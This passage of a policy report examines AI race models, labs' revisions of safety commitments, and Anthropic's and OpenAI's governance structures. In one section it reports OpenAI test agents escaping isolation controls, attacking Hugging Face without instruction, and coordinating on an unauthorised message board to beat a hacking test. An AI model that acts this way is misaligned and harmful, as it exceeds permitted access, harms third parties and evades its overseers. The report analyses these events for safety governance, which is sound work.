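Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about restraint by a single company. In their model, if one company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may benefit. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and with his standard numbers a small reduction by one company has no effect on the others. The disagreement matters for Anthropic's hope of leading by example, but neither paper can settle it without evidence of how real companies react.

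They also find that giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI closer. This makes the outcome safer when there are few companies, because they can pursue both speed and safety, but more dangerous when there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few companies.

Polborn (2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two, and adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines how much risk the others can end up taking. The model gives some support to David Sacks's claim that five competing companies bring out the best in everyone, but there is little support for it in the newer paper or in Gan's, where four companies are more dangerous than three. The models' results are more consistent on the harm done by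 a second serious competitor than on the effect of a fifth.

### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that companies calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one other participant.

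In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps and earned more in that round, whatever the rival chose. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and a tie split the prize. But a winner or tied player who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the participant's group.

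In the group where the maximum risk of loss was 90%, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units for certain over nine rounds. Two who always chose Unsafe would each accumulate 68 units but have a 90% chance of losing them, for an average of about 7. Participants still often chose Unsafe.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but they found almost no difference. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, and it did not. They added the 10% group later. It differed from the other two, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. A figure caption says there was less Unsafe play at 10%, while the regression estimates and the discussion point to more.

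The clearest other pattern the researchers found was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. After choosing Unsafe, players were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. A simpler analysis, which looks for one effect of position across all situations, also links Unsafe play to being ahead, but only weakly.

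The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, so chance is more likely to have produced some of the patterns. Players' choices also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the game, which makes it hard to say that one choice caused the next. Every participant had a rival, and without a group that played alone, the experiment cannot show that competition increased risk-taking.

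The setback also affected only the player who took the risk. The experiment therefore didn't test how people behave when one player's recklessness can harm everyone, which is the main difficulty in the models. Online volunteers playing a short game for small sums also have little in common with a board of directors. The results are most useful as a reason to look for imitation among real companies. If companies do imitate each other, one company's decision to cut safety would do more harm than it first appears.

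### What would have to be true of real companies

These models describe frontier developers only if arriving first brings a lasting advantage. The history so far is mixed. OpenAI's early lead with ChatGPT did not stop Anthropic from overtaking it in estimated revenue. Askell and colleagues warned that latecomers in other industries often do better because they can learn from the leader's work. If business customers keep switching to whichever AI model is best, companies have reason to stay close to the front, but each lead is worth less. Recursive self-improvement could change this by allowing a small lead to grow until nobody could catch up, and the theoretical models fit better the more companies believe this will happen.

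For competition to push safety down, safety work must also slow a company down. A long test before release can do this, as can running safety work on chips that could have trained a stronger model. Safety work that also makes an agent more reliable is less likely to slow a company down, and competition may even encourage it.

The models also assume that competitors agree about the danger, but Amodei is far more worried than Jensen Huang. Huang sells chips rather than frontier models, but a developer who shared his confidence would see no reason to slow down, even if it could verify that its rivals had. In that case, better evidence about the risk could do more for cooperation than better monitoring.

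Finally, companies would have to care mainly about their own losses. Some executives and many employees also care about what happens to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that this would make cooperation easier. Askell and her colleagues treated the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case, and warned that describing companies this way could encourage them to behave accordingly. But one company's good intentions have limited effect if a less scrupulous competitor is close behind. A rule shared by American companies would also not bind Chinese ones.

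## Whether written safety commitments hold under pressure

Game theory suggests that a promise to be careful is hard to keep when rivals have not made the same one. Since 2023, frontier developers have published safety frameworks containing such promises. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and many of the measures were voluntary. Several companies have since rewritten their promises, sometimes just as a model approached the point where the original promises would have applied.

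### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time. The promise was still there in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

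Anthropic's commitment was never quite unconditional. From October 2024, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. That month, Anthropic also stopped specifying tests in advance and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. Anthropic (2026) admits in its revision log that its last round of tests under the old rules was three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

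In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, so that it no longer had to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. That argument is reasonable, but because Anthropic made the change before the release, it never had to meet the stricter standard.

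On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to stop development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

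Gan's model only partly supports this argument, because a company that slows down alone still lowers the overall risk. But companies in that model keep their computing power and continue their safety research no matter how far they fall behind. Anthropic fears that if it falls behind, it will lose both the customers who pay for its computing and the strong AI models its researchers study.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that some of them now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. He thinks the *Wall Street Journal* oversimplified but wasn't wrong when it said that Anthropic had dialled back its commitments because of competition. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so the rules allowed the change. But it withdrew the promise when there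 was a growing chance of having to act on it. Two weeks earlier, the company had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

### What Anthropic promises now

The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic has also added regular risk reports, with outside review, and a roadmap of public safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one result, an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological weapons filters. Anthropic aimed for the system to match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses, and says the system did so in October, almost three months early. But the company both set this goal and judged whether it had been met.

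Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. A third promise concerns copying competitors' safeguards. "Highly capable" here roughly means models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
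| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' protections, delaying until it can |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. It can also choose to hold models back. It paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is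 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But these decisions depend on its leaders' judgement at the time.

### A threshold met in November

One of the policy's most serious thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress has doubled in speed and seems set to accelerate further, with AI likely to be a substantial reason. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year on some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

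On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. These statements are compatible because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress. Waiting for proof would also be risky, since by the time test results show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already finished.

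Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration and promised not to train or deploy a model without the required safeguards. Under its current policy, it plans to monitor its internal AI development closely, carry out ambitious security research, test its models for hidden goals and publish what it finds. Less than nine months after Anthropic dropped that promise, it reached a point where the promise could have mattered.

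Outside review has made Anthropic's account easier to check. The evaluation group METR examined an unredacted version of the company's August risk report. Anthropic had said publicly that progress had accelerated less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some of the forecasts, so outsiders cannot fully assess the November decision.

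Anthropic plans to publish another framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, rated a model's dangers as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if its danger after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that danger was high or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, kept only the High and Critical levels. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards the model needs.

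The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also relaxed some rules. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Critics also attacked the framework more broadly, including Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Some of the criticism concerned a new clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

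OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to changes elsewhere in the industry and attaches four conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also conclude that lowering its requirements would not make severe harm much more likely, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

With these conditions, the clause permits much less than simply copying a careless rival. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Small changes could also add up if each company lowers its safeguards slightly because another has done so, even if each can truthfully say that its own change made little difference.

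Anthropic made a similar exception before OpenAI did, in a 2024 footnote, and has since gone further. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, but Anthropic's general promise to stop was dropped even though no rival had yet created the situation Anthropic feared.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused some work on the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that eleven days later the company announced it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

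OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework as its models reached the highest risk level, Critical. The timing invites suspicion, but the new rules may be stricter. On 1 September, OpenAI still used the old framework to rate Astra as its first Critical model. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The old framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would put the new practices into writing.

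### Google DeepMind and the law

In its May 2024 safety framework, Google DeepMind also said that if a model approached a dangerous capability before protections were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In February 2025, it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that tight security at one company does little for society if others leave equally dangerous models easy to steal. That September, it broadened the framework to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

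All three companies have therefore made some of their protections depend on what competitors do. This complicates the idea of a race to the top, since companies can copy one another's exceptions as easily as their safeguards. But the similar wording doesn't prove that they copied one another, because they all face the same problem.

The law has begun to make some commitments harder to abandon. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. OpenAI responded in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for California and European law. It kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its main policy. Companies can therefore keep some of their most ambitious promises outside the documents that regulators enforce.

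### Do safety-oriented companies score higher?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed an earlier set of eight commitments that 16 companies made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included outside testing and protection of the companies' model weights. The researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one it had publicly documented by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports, so a company's score depended on what it had chosen to disclose.

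OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon came next after OpenAI, each with at least 60%. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 mostly don't develop models, and others may withhold details of their security to avoid helping thieves. A low score can therefore mean poor disclosure, a commitment that hardly applied or a broken promise.

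In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed what companies had promised, not whether they kept those promises. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework combining the best existing practices would have scored only 52%.

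The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They are more concerned that many commitments are too vague for anyone to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. Vague promises are also easier to keep, so a company may have broken few promises only because it made few clear ones.

In the newest comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded nine companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). One point is a full letter grade, so Anthropic led OpenAI by a little over a third of a letter. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI, now SpaceXAI, fell from fourth to seventh with a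 failing grade.

These results give Anthropic a modest advantage in the index, but OpenAI did better in the White House study. The two companies' scores are much closer to each other than to xAI's. A reputation for safety is therefore a weak guide to how the leading companies score. The institute is not neutral, since Tegmark campaigns for stronger limits on the industry.

The report's reviewers also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The report, published on 7 July, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad tests and work with outside evaluators. OpenAI's agents began their main attack on Hugging Face on 8 July.

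### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack, and had reduced some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The activity leading up to the breach began in May, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

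METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, as they tried to work out how to get past a common hacking test. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning that "might be the last one we get".

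OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the framework's strictest rules for development had not applied to this model. OpenAI may therefore have let this happen without breaking its main written promises, which were mostly about what a model needed before release.

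After the attack, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models with reinforcement learning. The system checks every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which requires about 20% more computing. The economic models predict that a racing company will try to avoid this kind of expense. Pachocki's explanation suggests a misjudgement rather than an effort to avoid the expense, but a company that underestimates the danger will also see less reason to spend money on protection.

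### Warnings before the attack

The *New York Times* reported on 29 September that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking, which makes Pachocki's explanation less satisfactory. How damaging the report is depends on how specific the warnings were, because employees of a large AI company raise many concerns and most are not followed by a disaster. A warning about unmonitored agents would be much stronger evidence of negligence than a general complaint that the company was moving too fast.

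A written policy can help such warnings bypass executives who might ignore them. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and gives its board quarterly updates on the reports. But that process covers only breaches of the policy, so employees who notice a danger it leaves out still need managers who will listen. OpenAI's framework largely left out the danger in this case.

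Anthropic has also had hacking incidents, which it blamed on misconfiguration in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. Misconfiguration suggests a setup mistake that people can correct once. If a model finds its own way into other people's computers, the problem is with the model, which may do the same elsewhere. The difference matters to lawmakers deciding whether companies need stricter rules, so the inaccurate explanation was a serious failure of candour even if the hacking did less damage than OpenAI's.

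Anthropic has also been slow to recognise changes inside the company. In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its AI development until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In November, it decided that it had met the threshold for accelerated research and disclosed the decision in another amendment to the prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has a stronger reason to correct one than to update a voluntary safety policy.

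## Whether ownership and board rules protect a company's mission

A company's managers can rewrite its safety framework, but rules about who owns the company and who chooses its directors are harder to change. Anthropic and OpenAI both present their rules as protection for their missions. These rules matter most when safety costs money that managers don't want to spend.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

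Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's commercial arm became one in October 2025. Anthropic says its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI. None automatically comes first, which gives directors freedom that ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) calls "wiggle room".

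Even directors of an ordinary company can delay a product for safety reasons, because judges rarely second-guess business decisions and a disaster would hurt shareholders too. Being a public benefit corporation matters more when a company is for sale. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must then usually seek the best price, while directors of a public benefit corporation can also consider what the buyer would do with the technology.

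Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so many investment funds could bring a case.

Winning would be much harder. The law protects directors if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A board that read the safety team's objections, discussed them and released the model anyway would probably meet that standard. Anyone the model harmed would have to rely on other laws, such as negligence law.

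A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a simple majority of shareholders' votes for this, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation under Nevada law and had dropped the status by May 2024.

Delaware requires these companies to report to shareholders on their public purpose at least every two years, but lets them assess themselves. Anthropic plans to report annually. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that the company has made significant progress, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". To protect its mission, the company relies mainly on an unusual division of power between its founders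 and a trust.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes who holds each class and what it gives them.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; also the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
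| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

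Anthropic's seven founders own about a tenth of the company, by Lichtenberg's share numbers, but a special share lets them win any general vote on which they agree. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, so the public decides. The founders lose the special share once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

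The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that these extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders. Each founder also has a large financial stake of about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that can choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one of those seats carries additional approval requirements, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Its trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but Anthropic (2026) says they hold no equity in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In late October 2026, one of the trust's five seats was empty. The others were held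 by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

None of the four trustees is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Trustees can also be independent of investors without being independent of managers. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. The prospect of a senior job could make other trustees reluctant to confront the company, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was too lenient as a trustee.

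The trust's power depends on whether it fills the seats it controls. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post from 7 October, found that one of those seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April, so its appointees had held all four seats for only weeks before Kreps left. The empty seat left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

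Founders cannot remove the trust's directors by themselves, because their 50.1% vote does not apply to those seats. But on Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. This gives employees considerable power. Some of them care deeply about safety, but many also own shares and would lose money if the company grew more slowly.

After the founders' special share lapses, the trust would hold the most power at Anthropic. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third facing election at a time, so outsiders would need longer to replace the board. Because the trust chooses most of the directors, Anthropic can already use a stock-exchange exemption for companies under concentrated control. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating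 committee, which would otherwise have to be independent.

### Following one delayed release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would raise its revenue by 10%, but its safety team wants another 90 days of tests. Anthropic would keep selling its existing models, so the delay would cost it only the extra 10%. Based on third-quarter revenue, that is about $1.7 billion, or just over 1% of the cash, short-term investments and credit the company had in September.

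Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are good enough. If they delay a release, public shareholders could do almost nothing to stop them. The founders would defeat a general shareholder vote if they voted together, and a lawsuit would have to overcome the legal protections for directors. The board could order the release, but with all its seats filled, it would need the support of at least one director chosen by the trust, unless the trust had failed to keep its directors in place.

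If Amodei and the officer want to release the model immediately, the safety team can object but has no veto. The board can order a delay or replace the chief executive. Its safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of two directors chosen by the trust, can press for either. But in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on such a release.

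The trustees cannot normally order a delay themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise Amodei, or replace directors who refuse to act and hope the new ones order a delay. By then, customers might already have the model. Anthropic could still withdraw it, since it runs on computers the company controls or rents, but some harm may be impossible to undo.

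The trust has a direct veto in one case. If Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its model adds little to the dangers other companies' AI already creates, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This safeguard is important because a company in a close race will often be tempted to make that argument. But whether the company is relying on it "heavily" is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic can revise the policy that requires the approval.

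If managers ignored the trust agreement, few outsiders could enforce it. Sharma found that shareholders would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing and throughout the case. At a company worth $1.75 trillion, that stake would be worth on the order of $100 billion. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement, but members of the public cannot.

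The arrangement therefore protects cautious managers from impatient investors better than it protects everyone else from managers who choose speed. Anthropic's critics worry mostly about managers choosing speed. Protection from investors is still valuable, because the chief executive of an ordinary listed company who gave up $1.7 billion might face an activist investor demanding new directors.

Axios suggested in June that Anthropic's obligation to balance profit and mission could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Even if some did, the share sale still set a record. Investors may have accepted the risk of costly safety decisions or expected few such decisions.

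### How OpenAI's board lost

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously successful, so it gave the company little reason to turn down an ordinary profitable product.

OpenAI's nonprofit board was a stronger safeguard. Its duty was to the charity's mission, and it could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval. On 17 November 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

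After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many stood to make money from a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left.

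OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff or Microsoft's computing power. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if it forced out a popular chief executive. The OpenAI case shows how investors and employees can defeat a board, but it does not show that the board was trying to stop a dangerous product. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to Altman's dismissal.

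### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have kept shares and spent its wealth on charitable work. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce charity law, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would remain in control.

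OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. Investors received ordinary shares without a cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove every director. OpenAI also signed an agreement with California's attorney general confirming that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a model's release, even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds.

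OpenAI's committee has more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trust normally does. But Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough, so the committee needs to know what is happening and be willing to overrule that decision. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement offered more protection than the earlier plan, but that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

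The foundation's stake in OpenAI adds to the problem. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value would also reduce the money available for charity. Anthropic's trust has no such stake. OpenAI has tried to limit conflicts by having the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve on the foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

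Musk, who had given OpenAI's nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the original mission. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. OpenAI completed it, and the new structure was still in place in November 2026. Musk had a competing AI company, so he stood to gain commercially from winning. The attorneys general, who had no such interest, secured specific powers for the nonprofit.

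OpenAI has since postponed its planned public listing to 2027. In June 2026, Axios had expected it to publish a prospectus before Anthropic priced its shares. The delay spares OpenAI some pressure from public investors, but may have little to do with its mission, since revenue below its own expectations would also be a good reason to wait.

Staying private also lets OpenAI disclose less. Less than a week before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, noted that the terms of Anthropic's trust were still secret. Anthropic published the trust agreement with the prospectus. A listing can therefore increase commercial pressure but also make it easier to see who is supposed to resist that pressure.

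### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes while owning less than 15% of its shares. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares with ten votes each. Musk received shares with extra votes when SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI, went public in June 2026.

Extra votes for founders are common in technology. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Founders can use those votes to spend money on safety when investors object, but they can just as easily use them to build faster or to keep a harmful product that makes money.

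Anthropic's founders have similar protection from public investors, but they must act as a group and do not choose most of the directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg can decide alone. No outside trust or charity chooses the directors of Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX. The founders of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years in talks to get a more independent legal structure for their laboratory, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

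### Whether any structure has stopped a profitable decision

The clearest case of ownership and board rules protecting a company's mission came in 2025, when OpenAI backed away from its plan to end nonprofit control. Investors wanted a more conventional company, but OpenAI had to keep the charity in charge, in large part because officials could take it to court. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so no attorney general oversees its mission as part of a charity's assets.

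Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's foundation is publicly known to have overruled managers to block a profitable model. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to stop development, and the trust did not prevent it. The directors chosen by the trust were not yet a majority of the board, and the trustees may have agreed with the change. Anthropic's executives have made some expensive safety decisions themselves, and their protection from shareholders may have made those decisions easier.

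Trustees could also have influence that outsiders never see. They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and a chief executive might delay a model after a private warning from people who can replace most of the board. Sharma proposes that boards require managers to record, before release, who overrode a safety pause and why. If companies published those records, outsiders could begin to tell whether a trust or committee had objected and whether the company had heeded the objection.

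## Whether companies will slow down or hold models back

Whether a company slows down still depends mainly on its executives' choices, whatever its ownership rules. In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and the heads of two rival companies publicly agreed. Since then, companies have paused some training and let in some outside evaluators, but they have also released stronger models.

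### Amodei's plan

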